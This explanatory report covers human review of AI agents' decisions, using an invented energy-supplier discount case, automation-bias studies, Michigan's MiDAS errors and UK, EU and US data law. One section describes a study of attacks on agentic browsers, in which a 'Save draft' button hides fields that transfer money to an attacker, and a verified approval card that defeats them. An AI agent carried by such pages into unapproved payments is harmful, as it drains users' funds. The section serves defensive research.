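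She also needs the authority to refuse. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the regulator's view that reviewers must be able to override the system and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it. Even without forbidding refusals, the supplier can discourage them by ranking its staff by cases closed, or by asking for a written reason only when they disagree with the agent, since both make approving easier. It could instead ask for a reason for approvals and refusals alike, and let a refusal take effect without a manager's signature.

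### What studies of automation bias have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two resulting errors: following bad advice, and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. A reviewer at the supplier would make the first error by approving the £22,800, and the second by overlooking that the payslip belongs to another customer.

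The effort required to disagree seems to affect whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A supplier whose screen has a one-click "approve" and a five-field form for "refuse" would likewise be making it more work to disagree.

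Experts also change correct answers to match an AI tool's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI tool. In 67 of 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the tool. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of the 560. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, although it seemed to make the errors larger.

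That 7% probably understates the danger of a wrong recommendation, because the tool was right in many of the 560 assessments. Measuring how persuasive bad advice is would require dividing the 38 by the number of cases in which the expert was initially right and the tool was wrong. The 29 corrections matter too, since a rule telling experts to ignore the tool would have prevented them.

Some studies find no automation bias at all. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four of the latter tested people with expertise on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the studies that found bias used paid participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. Three others combined experts with realistic tasks and found much weaker effects.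 (The survey's subtotals add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the exact split is uncertain.)

On this evidence, trained staff who care about the result should do better than people paid by the task. But a company can put its own staff in much the same position as the Mechanical Turk participants by rewarding speed and never telling them which of their decisions were wrong.

None of these figures measures how people respond to an agent's written case for taking away someone's discount. The tumour-cell experts, for example, received a percentage without an argument. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that fluent explanations make a language model's output seem more credible, and cites earlier research in which people skipped independent checks more often under a heavy mental load. The supplier could reasonably expect at least as much bias from a well-written summary,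 but it has to measure this among its own reviewers.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a state technology report described the system as designed to run without human intervention. The state Auditor General found that the agency had approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approvals. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the original amount.

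Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of the misrepresentation cases in the audit, but the people who got as far as a judge may have had better cases than the rest. The agency's own review measured errors more directly. It covered 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made by itself (Guardian report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database), and 93% of them were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The 93% figure comes from the agency, though people often attribute it to the Auditor General.

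The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 findings from the same period that had involved some staff work, the trade magazine Government Technology reported. By May 2017, it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| Fraud findings | Share that the agency reversed |
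|---|---|
| By the computer alone (22,427 reviewed) | 93% |
| With some staff involvement (partial count, May 2017) | About 47.5% |

The table shows that findings were still wrong nearly half the time when staff had handled them. Staff did not necessarily halve the error rate, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. The table also covers only findings of fraud, so it leaves out every false accusation that staff stopped. A later overall count, in an article that the AI Incident Database also reproduces, was about 44,000 errors in 62,784 findings, or 70%.

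A federal appeals court criticised MiDAS for giving people no chance to present evidence that they had done nothing wrong. Without that evidence, a reviewer at the agency would have had no grounds to overturn the computer's finding. From August 2015 the agency required trained staff to investigate and decide every fraud case, and to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

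The change came late for many of the accused. More than 1,000 declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, and the state finalised a $20 million settlement in 2024. Another Michigan department now uses an AI tool to check food-assistance payments before they go out. The department says that it reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, and that the tool caught over $150,000 in "potential" payment errors in about 1,500 of its checks. That wording leaves unclear how many of the errors a person later confirmed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications.

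Token review is also an issue in American health insurance. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, so the figure is best treated as an allegation, but if it is accurate, the doctors can't have read the patients' files.

### When the law counts a person's involvement

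The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a practical test for the UK rule on solely automated decisions. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it is right does not count as meaningful involvement. Neither does designing the system or setting its weights, because that happens long before the case arises.

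The ICO illustrates the test with a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see everybody's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, she studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections count as solely automated even though she clicked the button, while the decisions about the green candidates may not.

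The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the legal safeguards. The employers had volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit or name them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO's *Key findings* adds that the conflict between efficiency and real review was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

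The energy supplier would face the same conflict over withdrawals. If its reviewers study unclear cases but approve obvious-looking withdrawals in batches, the batch approvals are solely automated decisions. The supplier can then lawfully either give each withdrawal a real review or accept that it automates these decisions and provide the legal safeguards.

A high agreement rate is a warning sign of token review, but not proof of it. If 97% of proposals are right, a good reviewer will agree with most of them. In 2019, the regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The record must therefore show what the reviewer examined as well as what they decided.

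The ICO published its detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft for consultation in March. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, published in August, says that the regulator planned a final version for that summer and that a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect before 2027. An organisation should check whether the final text has replaced the draft before it relies on the wording. The rules on automated decisions are already law. *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers*, by Kerr-Shaw, Ridgway and colleagues, summarises an ICO report of January 2026 and says that these rules apply when an agent's actions significantly affect people.

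#### Suspensions and scores in EU law

When people review only the last step, the earlier steps are still automated. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over software that suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 of the GDPR among the grounds. Uber says that people reviewed all permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were generally short, according to TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'*. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). If the decision stands, a company that suspends people automatically and reviews the cases later will find it hard to argue that the suspensions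 were too minor to fall under Article 22.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked for details of her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Without this rule, the agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score.

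The Court did not rule on income estimates, which are what the energy supplier's broker sells. But if an EU supplier's staff nearly always withdrew the discount when the estimate was high, a customer could argue that the broker had in effect made the decision. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, but they may take it into account.

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A developer might try to meet the automation bias requirement with an on-screen warning, but that would do little to help a reviewer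 who has three minutes per case and no payslip to check.

The same article requires two people to check each remote biometric identification, both with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate.

### Comparing the remedies

*Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. At the supplier, a reviewer would read the payslip and enter the customer's yearly income before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer and doesn't solve the whole problem, since the tumour-cell experts had their own estimates and still abandoned 38 correct ones. But the supplier would have a record of every time the reviewer changed her mind, and could ask her which document persuaded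 her.

Longer explanations from the agent may make human review less effective. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, the reviewer can check the figure £1,900 in seconds if it appears next to a picture of the pay box. A paragraph on why £22,800 is a sound estimate gives her more reasons to believe the figure but no quick way to check it.

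Seeded errors are cases with known mistakes that an organisation mixes in with real ones. Airport security, for example, adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. The supplier could add two such cases a day and compare the results with its assumption that reviewers catch 80% of errors. If they catch 80 of the first 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to show whether the assumption is badly wrong. The test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the supplier plants, so it should copy them from past errors. It must also ensure that approving a planted case never changes a real account.

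Seeding also gives reviewers feedback they would otherwise lack. If 3% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who handles 30 cases a day sees about one real error a day and rarely finds out when she has missed one.

The evidence for workload limits is mixed. In the tumour-cell study, time pressure barely changed the number of overturned judgements, but the experts always had the sample in front of them. At the supplier, a heavy caseload could stop the reviewer from opening the payslip, so a limit seems worthwhile even without strong experimental support.

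A second reviewer, like a second data source, adds little if she repeats the first one's mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the errors the first one missed, 10% get through. If both read the same misleading summary, they could miss the same errors, and 20% would still get through.

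Simple agreement between two reviewers is a poor measure of review quality. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged the same 60 test results from a language-model application and agreed on 83.3% of them. Both strongly favored one of the two verdicts, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.359.

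Using an AI system as the second reviewer is cheaper, but it can share the first reviewer's faults. The same study used a Google Gemini model to judge an application built on another Gemini model, and states that this setup may not rule out a shared bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) finds that a false claim from an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of earlier claims also removed some helpful corrections.

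The supplier should hide the agent's conclusion from any second reviewer, human or AI, until that reviewer has reached their own. It would help even more to give a second human reviewer a different job, such as asking the payroll firm for the customer's monthly pay.

### The Verifiable Action Card

A reviewer can also fail to catch an error because the approval screen describes a different action from the one the agent will take. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) studies this problem in agentic browsers, which are AI agents that use websites through a person's own logins. Approval prompts usually take their wording from the model or a button's label, and an attacker can influence both. On one test page, a button marked "Save draft" has hidden fields that transfer 5,000 to the attacker. An ordinary prompt asks the user to approve saving a draft, and approving it triggers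 the transfer.

The card replaces that wording in four steps:

1. Before an action such as a payment, ordinary code reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to send.
2. The code compares them with the user's original request and flags any recipient or amount that the user never mentioned. It also flags a submission when the user only asked for information.
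3. The browser displays the details in its own window, which the web page can't alter, with "Deny" as the default.
4. As the form goes out, the code compares the recipient and amount with those the user approved, and cancels the action if they differ.

The last step addresses pages that show a legitimate recipient during approval and change it afterwards. Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios, including 13 attacks, though some models attempted only some of the scenarios.

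| Approval method | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A program played the user instead of a person. In the card's tests, it refused every action the card had flagged. In the tests of the ordinary prompt, it refused only if the description contained an alarming verb that didn't belong to the task. The 0% therefore means that the software exposed or cancelled every attack the agent attempted. It doesn't establish that a tired person would press "Deny". The card also asked for approval 0.94 times per legitimate task, so real users might soon start approving requests out of habit. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a study with people.

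For the supplier, such a card would expose a proposal that names the wrong account, or one that reclaims two years of discounts when the agent's summary mentions only a withdrawal. It would not reveal the back pay, because the agent does intend to withdraw the discount and did calculate £22,800. As with the action, the supplier has to build the evidence on the screen from the stored documents rather than from the agent's account of them.

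### A review screen for the discount

The bakery customer's case could look like this on the reviewer's screen. The gate's software fills in every row except the reviewer's answer and the agent's calculation.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Withdraw the low-income discount from this customer's account from 1 May | The instruction waiting to run |
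| Effect | The customer's bills rise; she has no other discount | The billing system |
| Evidence | The whole photo of the March payslip, with the pay boxes enlarged | The stored upload |
| Origin | Uploaded by the customer; the payroll firm has not confirmed it | The provenance record and trust label |
| Missing facts | Income of anyone else in the household | The scheme's list of required facts |
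| Excluded data | Broker's estimate, which describes the street and not the household | The gate's log |
| Reviewer's answer | Empty boxes for regular monthly pay and pay for the tax year | The reviewer |
| Agent's calculation | Hidden until she has filled in the boxes, then £1,900 × 12 = £22,800 | The agent's proposal |

The reviewer then chooses whether to keep the discount, withdraw it or ask the payroll firm. Each choice takes the same number of clicks and needs a short reason, and a withdrawal must also name the document that supports it. The "withdraw" button stays inactive until somebody supplies the missing fact about the household. If she closes the screen or runs out of time, the discount continues.

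Her approval is valid only for this account, this action and this version of the evidence. If the customer uploads an April payslip an hour later, the approval lapses and the gate runs again. The software stores both of the reviewer's answers, her reason and how long she had the payslip open, so the supplier can later tell whether she agreed after consideration or by reflex.

In this case she reads the payslip and enters £1,500 for regular pay and £18,400 for the year. The screen then shows the agent's figure of £22,800 next to hers, with the £400 of back pay in the enlarged box above. She keeps the discount and gives "back pay counted twelve times" as the reason.

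## Deciding when unclear origin or usage rights rule out automation

The reviewer's screen in the bakery case listed the broker's estimate as excluded and did not show her the figure. Usage rights are the legal or contractual permission to hold data and to use it for a particular purpose, and a person needs the same permission as an agent. Even if the reviewer knows the scheme and would give the estimate only the weight it deserves, that doesn't settle whether the supplier may use it against this customer at all.

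### True, lawfully held, and usable for this decision

Having permission to use a figure doesn't make it correct. The supplier may also have no right to hold a correct figure, for example if somebody copied it from a bank's files without permission. Even if the supplier holds a document lawfully, it may have no right to use it for a certain decision. If a customer sends a hospital letter to get on the priority list for power cuts, the supplier may keep it for that purpose, but it can't assume that it may also search the letter for signs of income.

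A company can have the right to use material in a certain way and still have no right to the copies it holds. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a US copyright case in which a federal court ruled that the AI company Anthropic's training of models on books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

The gate can handle these doubts with a simple rule. Let *h* be 1 if a document shows that the supplier may hold an item of data, and 0 otherwise. Let *u* be 1 if a document shows that the supplier may use the item for this decision, and 0 otherwise. The item enters the case only if

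*h* × *u* = 1.

The review thresholds apply only then. A good reviewer lets fewer errors through, but her work on the payslip or the estimate doesn't change *h* or *u*.

If a manager treats permission as a probability too, and goes ahead when the lawyers are 90% sure, the remaining 10% risk applies to every row of the file at once. In the earlier example, a 3% error rate left 180 withdrawals to correct after a month. If all of that month's withdrawals relied on the broker's file, and the supplier had no right to use it, there would be 6,000 cases to reopen.

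Human involvement solves some legal problems. If a person meaningfully reviews a decision, the rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply to it, though the rules on holding and using the data still do. If a contract forbids only automated use, a person may still consult the data. A lawyer who reads the contract may also find a permission that everyone had overlooked, but checking what the contract allows is a different job from reviewing a customer's case.

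### How to look for a missing permission

The supplier can work through four steps:

1. Write down the missing fact as a question that someone can answer. "Is the broker's file all right?" is too vague. "Does our contract allow us to use income estimates to decide whether a customer keeps a discount?" has an answer.
2. Ask whether the source, a licence, the customer's consent or another record can supply it.
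3. Give the question to one named person, with a date.
4. Until the answer arrives, decide the case without the data, or don't decide it.

In the second step, the supplier has to match the remedy to the gap. Consent to the supplier's use of personal data has to come from the customer, while wider rights under the supplier's contract with the broker have to come from the broker. Consent is a weak remedy if the customer would lose the discount by refusing, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Often the easiest solution is to use another record. If the supplier asks her for a payslip and explains what it is for, it no longer needs to find out whether it may use the estimate.

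Someone who handles contracts or data protection should be responsible for the question, because the reviewer has no time to chase a broker and the manager with a savings target has a reason to accept a vague answer. A deadline of, say, 20 working days prevents the data from being used indefinitely while the question is pending. If nobody has answered by then, the supplier excludes the data until somebody reopens the question with new evidence. The customer therefore loses nothing when the broker fails to answer, unlike under Robodebt, which treated people's silence as proof of debt.

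Deciding without the data means running the gate again on what remains, as with any exclusion.

| Situation | Example | What the gate does now | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown origin | An income figure in the customer's file with no source | Excludes the figure and asks for new evidence | A record of who stated the figure and on what terms |
| Disputed rights | A lender claims that the broker had no right to sell data from its loan applications | Excludes everything that came from the lender | A written settlement or a court ruling |
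| Incompatible purpose | An estimate that the supplier bought to choose who gets leaflets | Excludes it from withdrawals, while the leaflets may continue | Valid consent, a law that permits the use, or other evidence |
| Known prohibition | A contract that forbids decisions about eligibility | Blocks access for that use, and no reviewer can override the block | A new contract or a change in the law |

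If the broker can't tell which rows came from the lender, the dispute affects the whole file. Someone else's duty of confidentiality can also rule out using data. Suppose a debt adviser bound by such a duty emails a client's household budget to the supplier by mistake. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR (reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*), organisations should not process data further in ways that conflict with a binding obligation of secrecy. Recitals explain the law's articles and guide their interpretation. The supplier should return or delete the budget, however useful it would be.

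### Why the agent must not read excluded data

The trust labels described earlier let an agent read a doubtful document and then restrict what the agent may do. This restriction comes too late for data the supplier has no right to use, because reading the data is already a use.

An agent's use of a figure is hard to undo, because telling the agent to ignore the figure doesn't show that it did, and the agent may already have copied the figure elsewhere.

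Even an agent that never cites the estimate can act on it. If £31,000 appears next to a household's name, the agent may request three more documents and find a payslip that justifies withdrawing the household's discount. The payslip is legitimate evidence, but the supplier requested it only because of a figure it was not allowed to use. Neighbours with the same income and a lower estimate would keep their discounts.

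The supplier should therefore filter the data when software fetches it. When the agent opens a case to consider a withdrawal, its credential gives it access to the billing history and the uploads, but the database leaves out the broker's estimate. The same agent can see the estimate in a separate session, when it chooses addresses for leaflets.

#### What a rerun can show

Suppose the supplier learns in June that its agent has been reading forbidden estimates since April. It can rerun each case in a new session with the same model and the same evidence, minus the estimate and everything derived from it, including documents requested only because the estimate looked high. The provenance records should identify most of these documents.

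If the agent no longer proposes withdrawing the discount when it is rerun without the estimate, the estimate probably made the difference, and the supplier should restore the discount. If the agent still proposes the withdrawal, the remaining evidence may be enough for a new decision. That result doesn't make it lawful for the agent to have read the estimate earlier. It also doesn't prove that the estimate had no influence the first time, since the agent could have reached the same answer in a different way.

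A single rerun is also weak evidence because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the agent would propose a withdrawal in half of all runs without the estimate, one rerun has a 50% chance of agreeing with the original decision, while five independent reruns have a 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% chance of all agreeing. Several matching reruns show that the proposal is stable, though it could still be wrong, as with the back pay.

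### Purpose limitation under the GDPR

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways that are incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what to consider when an organisation wants to use data for a new purpose without consent or a law that allows it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* summarises these factors as the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people, and safeguards.

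Suppose the supplier bought the estimates to choose who gets leaflets about loft insulation, and now wants to use them to withdraw discounts.

| Factor | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, since advertising insulation has little to do with judging entitlement |
| Context of collection | Most customers don't know that the supplier bought the estimate and wouldn't expect it to affect their bills |
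| Nature of the data | Information about a household's finances |
| Consequences | A poor household could lose money it needs for heating |
| Safeguards | Verification and advance notice would reduce the harm |

The article doesn't weight the factors, so someone has to judge them together. Here only the safeguards favour the new use, and they mostly consist of getting the income data from another source. The supplier would have a much stronger case for using the same file to advertise the discount, because that purpose is close to the original one and a poor household would benefit.

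Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible new purpose needs a separate legal basis. The law firm Hogan Lovells says that it doesn't and that compatibility is what mainly matters. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* stresses that Article 6(4) is only a compatibility test and doesn't by itself make any processing lawful. A supplier can avoid this dispute by also recording a legal basis for the new use. Hogan Lovells adds that, under recital 50, the organisation must have met all the requirements for the original processing, so a compatible purpose doesn't make it lawful to reuse data that the organisation collected unlawfully.

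The United Kingdom now has its own version of the test, in Article 8A of its amended text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The test compares the new purpose with the one for which "the controller", the organisation responsible for the data, collected the data. On this wording, the supplier and the broker must each pass the test. The supplier could buy the file again and state from the start that it wants to check discounts, but the broker would still need the right to sell income data for that purpose.

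According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, an annex to the UK law lists conditions that limit the need for the usual assessment. A company's wish to spend less on discounts is unlikely to meet any of them.

### Routine use in US federal agencies

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's purpose limitation, but the Privacy Act of 1974, one of the laws at issue in the SAVE litigation, contains a similar test for federal agencies. An agency needs a person's written consent to disclose her records unless one of 13 exceptions applies. *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) calls routine use the most flexible of these exceptions and the most misunderstood. A routine use is a disclosure outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record, although the name suggests everyday work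 inside the agency.

For example, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, may give records to the Department of Justice to prosecute fraud. An agency that wants to add a routine use has to publish a notice saying who will receive the records and why, then wait 30 days for public comments. It has to consider the comments but doesn't have to answer them. The D.C. Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, confirmed that a disclosure must both have a compatible purpose and be covered by the published notice.

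An AI agent could fairly easily check whether a notice names the recipient and the purpose, but Barnes and Bernstein say that the agency must still decide whether each disclosure is compatible. An AI agent that sent out records whenever it found a matching notice would skip that decision. A person needs to be involved before the records leave the agency, because a reviewer at the receiving end can't fix a disclosure that the agency had no right to make.

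Within a single agency, staff may use a record if they need it for their official duties, even if those duties aren't compatible with the record's original purpose. A benefits agency could therefore use old records for a new kind of check without publishing a routine use.

### Permissible purpose and the American data broker

If the energy supplier and its broker were American companies, they would have to consider the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates companies that sell reports about consumers. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* lists the only permitted reasons for providing such a report, including credit, employment, insurance, some government benefits, and reviewing an account "to determine whether the consumer continues to meet the terms of the account". Nobody may obtain or use a report unless the purpose is on the list and the user has certified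 it.

An American supplier could perhaps rely on the account-review purpose if the income limit is one of the account's terms. But the list applies only if the broker's estimate is a "consumer report." According to *Regulate Data Brokers Using State Fair Credit Reporting Laws or DELETE Acts* (2026), by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the information has to concern something like a person's creditworthiness or mode of living. Someone must also use it, expect to use it or collect it to establish eligibility for credit, insurance, employment, government benefits or another purpose on the list.

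The purpose condition leaves room for dispute. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) notes that courts have focused on whether the provider intended the information for such a use. A proposal from the CFPB (2024), the US consumer-finance regulator, would generally have treated data about a person's income or financial tier as a consumer report, whatever the seller intended. The regulator withdrew the proposal in May 2025. Even under the existing guidance, a seller must still consider the expected use of its data, according to *Compliance Steps To Take As FCRA Enforcement Widens*, an article from the law firm Wiley.

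A file sold for marketing is a poor basis for withdrawing a discount, whether or not the estimate is a consumer report. If it is, the supplier needs a certified purpose and must notify customers when it acts against them, while the broker must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and investigate disputes. If it isn't, because the broker sells it only for marketing, customers have none of these protections under the Act. The broker also has a strong reason to forbid using the estimate for eligibility decisions in its contract, since allowing that use would help bring the estimate under the Act.

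State law can change the result. About half the states have their own credit-reporting laws, and in NCLC's comparison, Vermont's definition of a consumer report has no purpose requirement.

### Rights in the model and rights in the record

The data discussed so far is a record about one customer. The agent also contains a language model whose developer trained it on text that may include other people's personal data or copyrighted work. The supplier has to check both the customer record and the training text, but for different reasons.

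| | Training data | The record used in a case |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights are at stake | Mostly those of strangers whose data or work the developer used | This customer's, and those of whoever supplied the record |
| What the supplier needs to know | Whether it may run this model | Whether it may use this record for this decision |
| When to check | Before adopting a model, and after any ruling against the developer | For each source and each purpose |
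| What happens if the right is missing | The supplier may have to change or stop using the model | The gate excludes the record |

The right to train a model on data is separate from the right to process data with that model. The supplier needs the right to process the broker's file even if the model was trained lawfully, and a customer's permission to read her payslip does not authorise the developer's use of other people's data for training.

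The main European guidance on such models is *Opinion 28/2024* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities. The board adopted it in December 2024 after questions from the Irish authority. One question was how a model's use is affected if its developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. The opinion considers three scenarios.

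If the model still contains the personal data and the developer itself uses the model, regulators must judge case by case how far the original fault affects the later use. If the developer relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that weighs its interests against people's rights, the fault counts in that weighing.

The supplier's position would usually be different, because it runs a model that someone else built. If the model retains personal data, regulators should consider whether the supplier made an appropriate assessment before using the model. The EDPB mentions factors such as the source of the data, whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The higher the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the assessment should be. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies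 with data-protection law. The EDPB says that regulators may take this declaration into account, but that it isn't conclusive.

In the remaining scenario, the developer has made the model anonymous. If operating the model really involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that operation, and the developer's earlier fault shouldn't affect it. The developer's claim of anonymity isn't enough to establish this. When the supplier then feeds in customers' payslips, the GDPR applies to that processing as usual, but the developer's fault shouldn't make it unlawful.

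The opinion therefore falls well short of a ban on models with doubtful origins. But regulators can order a developer to erase some or all of a dataset, or even the model, if that is proportionate. A supplier whose agent depends on one model could lose that model at short notice, so it should know how it would handle discounts in the meantime. National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in violation of data-protection rules.

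#### What licence labels are worth

A supplier that checks a model's training data will mostly have licence labels to go on, and researchers have found these unreliable for years. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections and compared them with the licences listed on three websites. Developers use such datasets for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds.

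| Website | No licence listed | Listing too permissive | Too permissive, without the blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 9% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 16% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 2% |

The last column is recalculated from the counts in the paper. Mahari and colleagues treat a blank as too permissive if the dataset's real licence was restrictive, but a careful user would take a blank as a warning. The cases in the last column are more dangerous because the website displayed a freer licence than the researchers could confirm. They suspect that contributors often took the licence for a project's code to be the licence for its data. After a manual search, about 31% of the datasets still had no licence.

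More recent audits by a group at Queen's University in Canada follow licences from datasets through models to applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow nearly any use if the user passes on the licence text and notices. It found that 96.5% of the datasets didn't include the licence text.

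The newest of these audits, *Don't Trust the Label* from July 2026, covers 232,270 chains, each consisting of one dataset, one model and one application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Permissive licences were kept from the dataset through to the application in 95.1% of cases, but every type with stricter obligations was kept in fewer than 7%.

The 95.1% figure is weak evidence that developers were careful, because 90.6% of the licences in GitHub projects in the 2025 audit were permissive, so most permissive labels would have matched even if nobody had looked at them. The low survival of strict licences is more worrying, but it doesn't prove a violation in every case, because an application can license its own code permissively and still pass on a model's terms. Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels, not full legal texts, and their chains include only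 models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

Some licences written for AI models forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. In their study, only 4.2% of the steps from such a model to an application kept the licence type. A company that installs the application may never learn that the model's developer prohibited the company's planned use.

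None of these audits examined data brokers, whose contracts are private. But a broker's file also passes through several parties, and the last contract may grant more rights than the earlier ones allowed. The supplier should therefore ask what the broker's sources permit, as well as what the broker is willing to sell.

### What happens to the broker's estimate

In the discount case, the person who manages the broker contract gets the question and 20 working days to answer it. She finds that the contract allows "marketing and customer analysis" and doesn't mention eligibility. The broker replies that most figures are street averages and that its sources supplied their data for marketing. (These details are invented, like the rest of the case.)

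A street average can't establish one household's income. The supplier may hold the file if the broker acquired the data lawfully, but it has no clear right to use the file for withdrawals, and the compatibility factors weigh against that use. The gate therefore removes the income estimate from every withdrawal case before the agent opens the case.

If the supplier uses the estimate only to decide whom to ask for a payslip, it is still using the data in an eligibility check, even though "customer analysis" might seem to permit this. The risk is that only households on expensive streets have to prove their income. The supplier needs written permission from the broker and a documented compatibility assessment before it tries this. Until then, it can ask every household for proof at the yearly renewal, or choose households at random.

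If the broker offered a wider licence for an extra fee, the supplier could use the estimate only as a reason to start checking the household's income. It would still have to confirm that income from another source before a withdrawal, so the licence may not be worth the fee.

The exclusion doesn't affect the bakery customer, because her payslip already shows that she qualifies. A household whose only evidence of income on file is an estimate of £31,000 keeps its discount until the renewal.

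### When exclusion harms the people the data would help

Strict exclusion can also hurt poor households. Many people who qualify for a discount never apply, and a file of estimated incomes might help the supplier find them. Suppose the file would identify 1,000 eligible households that get no discount. If the supplier is not allowed to use the file to grant discounts, and only 400 of those households answer an invitation to apply, the other 600 keep paying too much.

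Under the GDPR, whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose depends partly on its consequences for the person, so an organisation may be able to use data to offer help when it could not use the same data to take help away. In this case, the supplier's marketing rights probably cover a letter about the discount. It can use the estimates to choose which households get the letter, then grant the discount based on evidence they send for that purpose. People also have little reason to refuse consent to a use that saves them money, and customers can always submit their own documents.

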